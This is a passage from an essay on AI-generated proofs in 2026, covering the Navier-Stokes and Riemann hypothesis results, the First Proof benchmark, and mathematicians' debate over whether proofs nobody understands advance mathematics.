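The two sides also disagree about authorship. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. Bubeck denies ever asking to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work. He says he offered to let Buckmaster be lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof, and thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of that version. Bubeck apologised for asking why anyone would risk their career over such accusations, a question Buckmaster had taken as a threat. OpenAI recognises the pair's priority on the forced Euler equations and, as Quanta Magazine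 reported, claims Navier-Stokes for itself.

Whoever is right, the agents did not invent the line of attack, so the dispute matters less to the question of autonomy than it might seem. If OpenAI is right, its agents took a published human strategy and closed a gap that the strategy's inventors had not managed to close. If the pair's drafts did reach the model, people had helped to close part of that gap too. The Euler proof that the agents found first is a better candidate for autonomous work, since it needs no outside force and, if Bubeck is right, did not use the pair's method.

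### The 722 manuscripts of October 2026

OpenAI used a much simpler procedure for its October results. For most of the roughly 4,000 problems, it gave an unreleased model only one prompt, so staff could not move agents to a more promising problem or carry an insight from one group to another. Unless the prompt contained a hint, the model had to find a method as well as a proof.

The model solved or made progress on 372 of the problems, and OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts about them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). Some of the problems were famous. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) mentions a result on Kakeya sets, which contain a line segment of length 1 in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, but mathematicians conjectured that it must still have the same dimension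 as the space around it. OpenAI's model proved this in four dimensions.

A success rate of 9 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how the company chose the 4,000 problems. A list full of minor questions would give a higher rate than a list of celebrated ones. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead tests models on a random sample of conjectures that mathematicians had stated in their papers. Still, the October release is stronger evidence of autonomous work than the Navier-Stokes proof, because 372 results from nearly every subfield can't all depend on one borrowed strategy or on close attention from the company's staff.

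It is weaker evidence on checking. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others within days. Lean would have rejected a step with the wrong sign, but only about 45 per cent of the papers came with code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). People had to check the rest. Seventeen corrections among 722 manuscripts is not many, but readers had barely had time to start checking.

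### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the function ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ..., which mathematicians extend from the values of s where this sum is finite to nearly all complex numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from a smooth estimate, and if the hypothesis is true, that deviation is about as small as it can be. One of OpenAI's October results was a "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", the weaker statement that the real parts of the zeros stay below some fixed number less than 1.

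On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). This differed from both of OpenAI's efforts. Bubeck's team managed agents without following the mathematics closely, whereas Alpöge worked on the mathematics himself, at least until near the end.

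His remark suggests that a person's ideas mattered early in the work and much less towards the end, but it is one participant's impression and does not specify which ideas were his. First Proof's organisers faced the same difficulty last summer, when they invited the public to try AI systems on a few extra problems. They asked entrants for complete transcripts of their exchanges with the model. A similar record would show how much Alpöge contributed.

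The checking needed much less human work. Alpöge published the proof as Lean code with a short note instead of a conventional paper, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main library, certified the proof the next day after several independent checks, according to their report, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

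Alpöge and Buckmaster's unforced Navier-Stokes proof, published the same day, also followed a path that specialists had expected to succeed. On the most famous problems in 2026, then, AI mainly completed strategies that people had started or helped to steer. OpenAI's October results show that AI can also solve many less famous problems without such help.

### First Proof

Almost everything known about how AI produced these proofs comes from people who work for AI companies or compete with them. A group of mathematicians started First Proof to get independent evidence. They give AI systems research questions that they or their colleagues have answered but not published, so the answers are not online or in any model's training data.

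*First Proof* (2026), which introduced the test in February, limits it to the last and best-specified stage of research, when mathematicians already understand the question and the framework. In terms of the five steps, people choose the problem, and the AI has to find a method, carry it through and write up the proof. The first ten questions were mostly lemmas, statements that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger theorem. The organisers avoided questions whose answers need more than five pages and questions that involve pictures, since AI models were notoriously bad at visual reasoning. They published the answers in encrypted form and gave everyone a week to attempt the questions.

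Howlett (2026) reports in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that OpenAI's model appeared to solve five of the ten problems and Google DeepMind's Aletheia six, although experts disagreed about one of those. Together they solved as many as eight, at least partially. The best public models had solved only two in the organisers' own trials, and outside groups that linked several models added one more.

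The gap might have come from better unreleased models or from human help, and the organisers could not tell which. Google said nobody had intervened. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that for some problems the company presented the best of a few attempts, "selected by human judgment". If a model writes four proofs and a mathematician picks the correct one, the mathematician has done the checking.

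*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers ran every system themselves for the second batch, in June. Contributors could not work for AI companies during the project, and they could discuss their questions with an AI model only through a service that kept no data. Before the test, they tried their questions on several public models, none of which solved any of the ten that the organisers finally used. Each system then received all ten at once and had 24 hours to answer them, without further contact. The 30 graders at Harvard received the answers under animal names, to hide which system had written each one. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only routine corrections that nobody would have to review.

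*Nature* called it the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. The test covered OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three "harnesses", academic teams' programs that call public models repeatedly and have them check one another's work. Johnson reported that Tao belonged to one of these teams. Between them, the four systems passed seven problems, and the best got six or seven basically right by itself, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

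How long a problem takes a mathematician is evidently a poor guide to whether AI can solve it. One problem was to determine whether a heat equation with random disturbances can settle into more than one long-run statistical state. Three mathematicians had needed four to five weeks to find the answer, and one AI system proved it by a new approach that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem by Larry Guth of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which he had solved in about two weeks while spending a third of his working time on it.

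Another problem came from Richard Schwartz of Brown University, who had recently proved that a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a smooth Möbius band. He asked for a similar result about surfaces made of triangles that may stretch. Three AI systems solved the problem, all by adapting his earlier proof. Several answers borrowed his wording and even his labels for points without citing him, which would have counted as plagiarism if a human had submitted them. As with Navier-Stokes, the systems extended a human method from the literature, but this time they found it without anyone pointing them to it.

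Abouzaid and colleagues also report that the answers tended to explain routine steps in great detail and cover the hardest ones too briefly, sometimes citing "standard arguments" or a paper that did not contain the result. A person still has to decide whether a step missing from the proof is true.

The organisers published the third batch of problems on 14 October. To discourage plausible but wrong answers, they changed the scoring to run from −1 to 1, so that a system could lose points for wasting referees' time with a bad proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the results. ProofCouncil, a harness that had also entered in June, solved nine of the ten problems. GPT-6 Astra solved seven and MerLean solved four. Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, left five problems unanswered and solved three of the other five. Humanize,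 which uses models that anyone can download, solved none.

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human solution | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | The entrants | The organisers | The organisers |
| Who judged the answers | Mathematicians, informally | Two or three referees per answer | Two or three referees per answer |
| Best single system | About 6 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

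The steady progress in the last row may be only apparent. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the second and third batches, because both the problems and the scoring changed. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), an essay by a mathematician who expects AI to keep improving, says First Proof gives researchers the most comprehensive picture available but is too new to extrapolate from. Each batch also has only ten problems, so one or two lucky choices could change a score noticeably.

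The best system solved nine in ten First Proof problems, while OpenAI's unreleased model made any progress on only one in eleven of its 4,000, probably because of how the problems were chosen. Every First Proof question has a proof of a few pages that somebody has already found. An open problem may need a proof of several hundred pages or ideas that nobody has had yet, or the statement to be proved may be false. First Proof measures how well AI does the work that a mathematician might give to a capable colleague once she knows roughly what is true. It is much weaker evidence of how often AI can settle questions that nobody has been able to answer.

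### The steps people still supplied in December 2026

People chose the problem in every one of these cases, but nobody had asked AI to choose, so the cases don't show that it can't. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposals for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions, so there is the least evidence about the part of research that is most important in Williams's scheme.

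The single-prompt results and the best First Proof answers show that the method no longer has to come from a person, and they satisfy the condition in the debate for a large class of precisely stated questions. People still supplied or guided the strategy for Navier-Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, but these are only a few cases, and they may reflect how the work happened to begin more than what AI needs. Once a strategy exists, AI now does most of the search for the proof, and even Alpöge, an accomplished mathematician, could not keep up.

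How much checking people must do depends on the form of the proof. If it is in Lean, they only have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. If it is in ordinary prose, as in more than half of OpenAI's October papers, specialists still have to read it, and the referees in June found that the crucial step was often the one with the least explanation.

AI also writes up its own proofs, but often badly. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", Quanta Magazine reported. Lean confirmed that it was correct. The two men then worked on a readable version until news of OpenAI's result forced them to publish, and Buckmaster apologised for the Euler paper still being "AI slop".

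## Whether a proof is worth much if nobody understands it

The proof that Buckmaster found horrendous was correct, but many mathematicians think a proof nobody can follow is worth much less than it seems. They reason that the aim of mathematics is human understanding, and that solving a famous problem used to be a good sign that understanding had grown, because people could hardly solve one without understanding more. AI can now solve such problems while people understand no more than before. If this is right, the number of solved problems no longer measures progress in mathematics.

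### Thurston's view of what mathematicians produce

William Thurston, an American geometer who won the Fields Medal in 1982, is the best-known defender of the idea that mathematics aims at understanding. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston (1994) asks how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. He doesn't start by asking how they prove theorems, because that would assume that progress consists of theorems.

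Thurston notes that people who are new to computers sometimes print a table of the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't really want it. He also discusses the theorem that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in the 1970s with a massive computer calculation, which caused much controversy. Thurston thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem, and that people were unhappy because they still wanted to understand why it was true.

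By "understanding", Thurston means roughly the ability to think about the same idea in several ways. The derivative of a function is the slope of its graph, but it is also an instantaneous speed, the best straight-line approximation near a point, and what the graph looks like under an ever stronger microscope. A formal proof needs only one definition, but a person who can switch between these pictures will notice uses for the derivative that someone with only the definition would miss. Thurston therefore measures success by whether mathematicians' work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics".

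*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that mathematicians often quote Thurston's essay without its context. Thurston was defending his research on the possible shapes of three-dimensional spaces, which was one of the examples Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used when they criticised speculative mathematics that lacks complete written proofs. Jaffe and Quinn replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that he had described the kind of understanding a teacher might want to give students, and had steered the discussion away from honest labelling of results and reliable written proofs.

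Jaffe and Quinn had a point in 1994, when it was hard to rely on a theorem whose proof existed mainly in its author's head. An AI proof checked in Lean is now as reliable as they could have asked for, but it may offer almost none of the human understanding that Thurston wanted.

Someone who does not share Thurston's taste may still need understanding for practical reasons. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that understanding can't be separated from usefulness. People who take answers from mathematicians and ignore the explanations can lack the understanding they need to work out what to ask. For example, an engineer who learns only that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations can blow up does not know which flows come close to doing so, or whether that is a sensible question.

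### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration based on this reasoning. Tao (2026) printed the full text in his blog post *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The declaration came out of a week of discussions among the signatories, and Tao regretted that they had not had time to consult more widely.

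The medallists accept that language models can solve major open problems in many fields. They object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark, which they say harms mathematics and the people who do it. They write that mathematicians have used famous problems as landmarks to judge how well they understood their subject. A solution used to start a long process of talks, discussion and simplification, ideally ending in a textbook account that a student could follow. Some of the ideas became everyday tools decades or centuries later.

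In their view, solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. They also complain that companies rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or due credit to earlier work. They argue that AI's ideas will never become fully alive unless mathematicians are willing to develop them and connect them with the rest of the subject. They expect other professions to face the same trouble, because years of training have always produced both finished work and people who can ask new questions.

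The declaration contains few specific requests. The signatories want mathematicians, AI companies and society to deal with these issues urgently, and they invite others to sign. They do not call for a moratorium or propose any rule about publication. They write that AI could enhance and accelerate genuine mathematical study, and that the outcome will depend largely on the people who control the technology.

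The signers won their medals between 1978 and 2026. They are Pierre Deligne, Simon Donaldson, Shigefumi Mori, Pierre-Louis Lions, Efim Zelmanov, Maxim Kontsevich, Curt McMullen, Andrei Okounkov, Terence Tao, Wendelin Werner, Elon Lindenstrauss, Ngô Bảo Châu, Stanislav Smirnov, Cédric Villani, Artur Avila, Manjul Bhargava, Martin Hairer, Caucher Birkar, Alessio Figalli, Peter Scholze, Hugo Duminil-Copin, June Huh, James Maynard, Maryna Viazovska and Yu Deng. Tao had promoted AI for years and Hairer helped to start First Proof, so it would be hard to dismiss the group as people who have ignored AI.

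They do overstate one step when they call the solution of a famous problem "a certain sign" of new insights. The four-colour problem was famous, and many mathematicians felt they had learned little from its solution. Thurston's early career also fits this claim poorly. He quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, and within a couple of years people were advising one another to stay out of the field because he was "cleaning it out".

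Thurston believed that plenty of interesting questions remained. He blamed the exodus partly on his papers, which were too difficult for newcomers to learn from, and partly on other people's need to prove their own theorems to get credit. So a human mathematician can also solve problems faster than his colleagues can absorb the solutions. This was rare enough that a solved problem remained a good sign of progress, but with AI it may become normal.

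### Bessis on paying for theorems

In *The fall of the theorem economy* (April 2026), David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, argues that the profession rewards its members for theorems although its real product is clarity. He takes the idea that the product is clarity from a reply that William Thurston wrote to an anxious undergraduate on MathOverflow on 30 October 2010. In the same reply, quoted in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), Thurston added that mathematics exists only in "a living community of mathematicians".

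Bessis uses his own career as evidence. He thinks his best work is two definitions in a preprint that he never submitted to a journal. Other people cited them, and the language he had invented appeared in a 700-page book. Finding the right concept had been the hard part, but he owed his reputation to a different paper, in which he used one of the definitions to settle a well-known conjecture.

He thinks this system worked well for a long time. Theorems are much easier to judge than concepts, so rewarding them protected the profession from favouritism. And since people could rarely prove a big conjecture without a new idea, a proof was good evidence that its author had had one. Because of AI, that is no longer true.

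One of Bessis's examples is Maryna Viazovska's work on the densest way to pack equal spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Volunteers had spent years translating her proofs into Lean. Early in 2026 the company Math Inc built on their work, went silent and then announced a finished translation of 200,000 lines. Bessis says the volunteers were furious. They wanted "canonization", a term he borrows from the mathematician Alex Kontorovich for turning a one-off formal proof into general, reusable definitions and lemmas. That work remained to be done, and nobody would now get much credit for it.

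Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into a layer that people can understand and a layer he calls "Mathslop", made up of results known to be correct through proofs no human has ever understood. He also imagined that within a year an AI company might spend billions on the Riemann hypothesis and produce a 2-million-line Lean proof, though he did not expect exactly that. Seven months later, Alpöge released a Lean proof more than eight times as long.

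He admits that his argument leaves the profession with a difficulty. Mathematicians rewarded theorems because clarity is intangible and hard to measure, and it still is. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) would give novel and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of credit that new proofs have had. But experts are much more likely to disagree about whether an explanation is compelling than about whether Lean accepts a proof.

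### From finding proofs to digesting them

Tao describes the same change as a move from scarcity to abundance. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (August 2026), he distinguishes generating a proof from verifying it and from explaining it, and asks what happens if AI produces a long proof that is certainly correct but that nobody understands, including the people who prompted it. He calls the remaining work digestion, which means reading a proof, simplifying it, explaining it and connecting it with other results until people understand it.

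AI can speed up generation and verification because, unlike digestion, both have a clear target. Tao calls digestion "subjective and human-paced", according to Panidapu's *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*. Thurston estimated that specialists need a few hours or perhaps days to understand a paper of 15 or 20 pages in their own subfield. At two days each, one reader would need nearly six working years for the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in a single day in October. Nobody is a specialist in all those subjects, and few of the manuscripts are as clear as the papers Thurston had in mind.

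Some mathematicians who work with AI find that checking slows them down. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), about an AI-guided project on Banach spaces (a kind of space that can have infinitely many dimensions), names verification as one of the main bottlenecks. *Turing Agent* (2026), which presents a system that translates research proofs into Lean, also treats verification as a defining problem of the new era. This is compatible with Tao's view. When AI writes proofs in ordinary prose, people first have to check whether they are right. As software gets better at turning prose into Lean, checking takes less time and digestion takes up a larger share of the time that remains.

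Formal proofs can make mathematics harder to understand. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) reports Tao's observation that agents write much longer proofs than a person would and rarely work out by themselves how to reorganise them to make them readable. A formal library maintained by agents therefore grows faster than anyone can read it. The proposal adds that it is unclear in what sense mathematicians as a group know a theorem if none of them has read its proof.

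Mathematicians have always relied on theorems whose proofs they had not read. This made Thurston suspicious when he was a student, but he found that he could ask people, who could explain the proof or send him to someone who could. If nobody has read an AI proof, nobody can explain it, and mathematicians know that the theorem is true much as a person knows a date from an encyclopaedia.

### What experts learned from the Navier-Stokes proof

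Two weeks after OpenAI published its Navier-Stokes proof, NPR asked experts what they had got out of it for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), and most of the answers were discouraging. Maynard said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, complained that the paper does not explain which parts are important and which are routine, or how its ideas connect to anything else. He thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

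The headline goes too far, because by then people knew that a smooth force can make the equations blow up, which many of them had expected but nobody had proved before. They also had a description of the collapsing vortex in which it happens, but they didn't have a method they could use elsewhere. Buckmaster told NPR that deeper insight into Navier-Stokes would probably provide a new toolkit for understanding complicated flows, which could improve models of turbulence. Nobody seems to have found that toolkit in OpenAI's paper in September.

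Two weeks is also very little time to digest 166 pages of new analysis. Specialists might need a year even if a person had written them well. Thurston tried hard to convey his real thoughts in the notes he sent out on three-dimensional spaces. Readers told him the notes were beautiful, but their seminar had spent three weeks on the details of a single section.

The evidence since September is mixed. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved blow-up without a force by a separate strategy, so the most important later result on these equations did not come from understanding OpenAI's proof. But experts have found ideas in other badly written AI papers. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, regards the release of OpenAI's October manuscripts as a watershed in the history of mathematics. He calls them "atrociously written" but credits them with some tremendous ideas,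 which specialists could recognise only by beginning to understand them.

### The Riemann proof, from 17 million lines to 76,000

The Riemann proof is a more extreme case. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes how Alpöge announced it in a four-page note, while the proof itself was an archive of 17 million lines of Lean code. He had also tried to produce a version for people to read, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

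The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis could be checked without anyone reading it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 of its modules compiled without errors and that one independently written checking program accepted the full proof in less than half an hour. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis as already stated in Lean's main library, a statement experts had carefully vetted. They looked forward to work explaining the proof's new ideas. On 22 November, KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) observed that the proof's correctness was largely settled but that nobody had yet understood it.

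Three days later a version of 76,000 lines appeared. Michael Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), also confirmed that version with computer checks. At 50 lines to a page, it would fill about 1,500 pages, compared with about 340,000 for the original. Someone would have had to read about 39 lines a second without sleeping to finish the original in those five days, so software almost certainly did most of the cutting.

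Length is a poor guide to how hard a proof is to understand, though. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) pointed to another Lean project, which took 240 million lines to check the Riemann hypothesis only up to a height of 10⁸, a range with finitely many zeros. That is fourteen times as many lines as Alpöge's original proof of the whole hypothesis, yet checking zeros up to some height is easy to explain. A much shorter proof can depend on an idea that nobody has grasped. With the 76,000 lines, experts have far less to search, but they still have to find the new ideas.

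The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof nobody understands falls short of what a proof should be. Proofs have done their job, they say, because people could grasp and share them. A reader who can in principle check every step alone has a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it.

This is a good account of why mathematicians value proofs, but the Riemann proof passes part of their test. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun the checks instead of taking Alpöge's word. They do have to trust the checking software, but several independent programs agree, and two of them have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. The reader does not learn why the zeros lie where they do, which is a serious loss but no reason to doubt the result.

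### Whether AI can do the explaining

Much of the worry would disappear if AI could explain proofs as well as it finds them. It has had some success at this. In January 2026 an AI system called Aristotle solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős with a formal proof. Boris Alexeev then ran Aristotle on that proof to get a simpler one. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) gives an account in ordinary mathematical language, based on the simpler proof.

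In physics, an AI model found a simple formula behind a complicated expression for an amplitude, a quantity physicists use to calculate how particles scatter. Anthropic (2026) noted in a research round-up that the researchers had already used the same approach to calculate amplitudes for gravitons. The simplification led to new work almost at once, which is what mathematicians hope to get from digesting a proof.

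When OpenAI released proofs of ten long-standing open problems in the summer, it included a document in which the model reconstructs how each proof was found (Willison, 2026). This might supply some of the lessons Tao finds missing when AI goes straight to the answer. But the model based its account on reasoning that OpenAI has not published, so outsiders can't tell whether it is accurate.

AI write-ups are usually much less helpful. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen examined an OpenAI proof in his own field, quantum computing. The write-up explains the routine preparations at length, then introduces the crucial step deep in the paper as if it were obvious. The referees of First Proof had made the same complaint in June. Such write-ups leave students with little understanding of the part most worth learning.

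Tao says AI has "a decidedly mixed record" at exposition. He expects it to improve considerably, but thinks its writing could become too smooth. Typos and poor organisation make a paper harder to read for no benefit, but readers learn by struggling with the difficulty of the mathematics itself. If AI removes both kinds of difficulty, he warns, the text will be "easy to read and hard to learn from".

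Nearly all these judgements are experts' reactions to individual papers. A better test would give some mathematicians an AI's explanation of a proof and others a human colleague's, then ask both groups to use the method on a new problem. Readers often think they have understood a fluent explanation when they have not, so asking whether they liked it would show little.

The November paper by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu on the unforced Euler equations is the best evidence that AI-assisted proofs can be readable. OpenAI's agents had already proved in September that solutions to these equations can blow up, so the November paper would have been largely unnecessary if mathematicians wanted only to know whether the result was true. Haste may be one reason why other papers are so bad, including the one that Alpöge and Buckmaster rushed out in September.

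Some students now want to use AI to help digest proofs. A group at the California Institute of Technology had planned a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would use AI to solve open problems, but thousands of people signed a letter against it. After talks with the opponents, the organisers decided to look for new proofs of old results instead, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in October. One candidate is a human-written proof that filled an entire journal issue in 1963, at more than 250 pages. Others have since simplified it, but it is still long and difficult.

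### What a bare answer is worth

Even a proof that nobody understands can be very useful. In 1920, Harald Cramér showed that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the gap between a prime p and the next prime is at most a constant times √p·log p. His result became unconditional on 20 November 2026, as did every other theorem that number theorists had proved on the same assumption. Nobody had to understand Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis, because Cramér's argument, which people understand well, requires only that the hypothesis be true.

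An answer also lets people move on to other problems, whether they were searching for a zero of the zeta function off the critical line or trying to prove that Navier-Stokes flows always stay smooth. Thurston's table of 10,000 primes is a slightly unfair comparison, because hardly any theorem depends on that table, while hundreds of papers depend on the Riemann hypothesis.

Bessis accepts that answers sometimes matter more than explanations. He would think it rational to spend $10 billion on computing to solve the equations of plasma containment if that brought fusion power sooner, even if nobody understood the solution for another century or two. He says he wouldn't think the same of the Riemann hypothesis, which he values mainly for what people learn from it. By this standard, the worth of a proof nobody understands depends on what people want to do with the theorem.

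Most theorems have fewer uses than the Riemann hypothesis, and the method of a proof often matters more than its conclusion. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, expects no direct practical benefit from any of OpenAI's October results. But in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he is sure that if mathematicians understood the clever ideas in all 372 solutions, they would use them to do all sorts of new things, some of them practical. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre, unless people are happy to let AI do the understanding and applying as well.

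That exception weakens Cohn's practical argument for human understanding. He may be right that somebody has to understand a result before anyone can make good use of it, but in time that somebody could be an AI system, which would read the 372 papers and develop their ideas without waiting for people. Thurston's view would still hold, because he wanted people to understand mathematics, and not merely so that they could prove the next theorem.

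## Whether posing questions will remain human work

Even if AI finds the proofs and learns to explain them, someone still has to decide what to ask. Antonio Auffinger told AFP that many mathematicians expect people to keep that job. Some work is already divided this way. *A paradigm shift in mathematics* (Haggstrom, 2026) recounts how, early in 2026, two AI models solved a problem about cycles in directed graphs (networks of one-way links) that the computer scientist Donald Knuth was still working on.

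Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* links this expectation to how mathematicians responded to earlier machines. When computers made multiplication and algebraic manipulation easy, people found new problems that computers couldn't solve. In his 2014 book *How Not to Be Wrong*, Jordan Ellenberg wrote that mathematics would probably be fine unless machines completely surpassed people's mental powers and ended civilisation. Another mathematician told the newsletter that as AI gets stronger, "we'll redefine what are technical details".

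This history offers limited reassurance because, unlike a calculator, a model like the one behind OpenAI's October results can attempt the harder problem that a mathematician takes up next. People therefore gain little by moving to other precisely stated questions. They would instead have to be better than AI at choosing the questions.

### What posing a question involves

Writing down an unanswered question takes no talent. Nobody knows whether the decimal expansion of π contains a million sevens in a row, and replacing a million with any larger number gives another open question. The website Left to Solve offers AI agents 57,410 open problems to work on and has already stated 1,939 of them in Lean.

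Judging which questions are fruitful is much harder. A question is fruitful if work on it produces methods, concepts and further questions that people can use elsewhere. Mathematicians can only guess this in advance, and it may take decades to learn whether they guessed well. Part of the skill is wording the question precisely. Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, some of them ambiguous, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester worked out the most sensible version of each for his website, according to Quanta Magazine (2026).

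Setting a research programme means deciding what many people should try to understand over many years, and which new concepts they will need. In 1967 Robert Langlands sent André Weil a 17-page letter proposing deep links between number theory and the study of symmetry. Mathematicians have been working out those links ever since, and no single theorem would complete the programme. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) notes that no rules govern what objects a new framework may contain, and that nobody can declare it right or wrong as they can a proof. It succeeds if it keeps appearing in different branches of mathematics and other people adopt it.

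The claim is that AI will answer precise questions while people judge which questions are fruitful and set the research programmes. This could mean that AI won't be able to do those jobs, or only that people will keep them even if AI could do them, just as the owner of a company can set its goals without being the cleverest person in it.

### How Fermat's Last Theorem became fruitful

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat wrote that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Hardly anything depends on whether this is true. In 1816 Carl Friedrich Gauss said this isolated statement interested him little, because he could easily write down many others that nobody could prove or refute. At first sight Fermat's claim is no better than the question about sevens in π.

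Its value came from attempts to prove it. If n is an odd prime p, the left side splits into factors:

aᵖ + bᵖ = (a + b)(a + ζb)(a + ζ²b) ⋯ (a + ζᵖ⁻¹b),

where ζ is a complex number other than 1 whose p-th power is 1. The product has to equal cᵖ. Suppose that numbers built from ζ break into primes in only one way, as ordinary whole numbers do. If the factors have nothing in common, each must then be essentially a p-th power, and from there one can try to reach a contradiction. Gabriel Lamé announced a proof along these lines in 1847.

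But Ernst Kummer had already found that this assumption fails for some primes, the smallest of which is 23. An easier example uses numbers built from √−5, where 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors can be broken down further. Kummer restored unique factorisation by introducing "ideal numbers", and proved Fermat's statement for every prime exponent below 100 except 37, 59 and 67. Richard Dedekind later developed ideal numbers into ideals, which algebra students still learn.

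Fermat's question led to new mathematics again in the 1980s. Gerhard Frey suggested that a solution of Fermat's equation would give a strange elliptic curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), and in 1986 Ken Ribet proved that this curve would violate a conjecture linking elliptic curves to modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions. Andrew Wiles then proved enough of the conjecture to settle Fermat's statement, with help from Richard Taylor on the last step. According to Physics World, Wiles won the 2016 Abel Prize for the new tools he had developed as well as for the proof. Others used his methods to prove the rest of the conjecture, which is part of Langlands's programme.

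If AI had delivered a checked proof in 1840, number theory might have lost some of this, though it is hard to say how much. Kummer might well have invented his ideal numbers anyway, because he cared more about the higher reciprocity laws, which required the same kind of numbers.

### Tao's argument about Navier-Stokes

Tao applied this reasoning to Navier-Stokes in a six-part Mastodon thread on 3 September 2026, five days before OpenAI's announcement. He wrote that the problem had been on track to become one of the best examples of AI-assisted success, because AI tools could have helped both to solve it and to prepare the next round of progress. He now thought it increasingly realistic that a mostly AI-generated solution would appear and spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

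He argues that because the answer has little practical value, most of the benefit has to come from what people learn while looking for it. Neither a proof that flows always stay smooth nor an exceptional flow that blows up would transform the models that engineers and weather forecasters use.

The thread also discussed the usual way of looking for a blow-up, which starts with a candidate found by simulation or machine learning. A few days later Tao pointed to a new example for the Euler equations by Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar. Their candidate appeared stable in numerical tests, but no one had rigorously proved its stability, and doing so might take an enormous amount of computation and theory. Mathematicians who did that work would probably develop estimates and numerical methods useful for other equations.

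Few mathematicians will spend five years on a question that already has a solution, and Tao expected that a mostly AI-generated solution might not contain the same lessons as a human one.

The effect is real, since human mathematicians have emptied fields in this way too, as William Thurston did with foliations in the 1970s. Developments on Navier-Stokes after September only partly support Tao. OpenAI's proof left the unforced question open, and Alpöge and Buckmaster's November proof used the kind of approach the thread had discussed. When Tao announced the November results on his blog, he ordered them from most to least digested, starting with the human-readable Euler proof and ending with the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The damage an AI-assisted solution does evidently depends on how its authors write it up.

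Mathematicians now know that the unforced Euler equations blow up, so the stability proof that Anandkumar's candidate still lacks would no longer answer the main question. If nobody finishes the proof, that will be a little evidence for Tao's view.

### The supply of good problems

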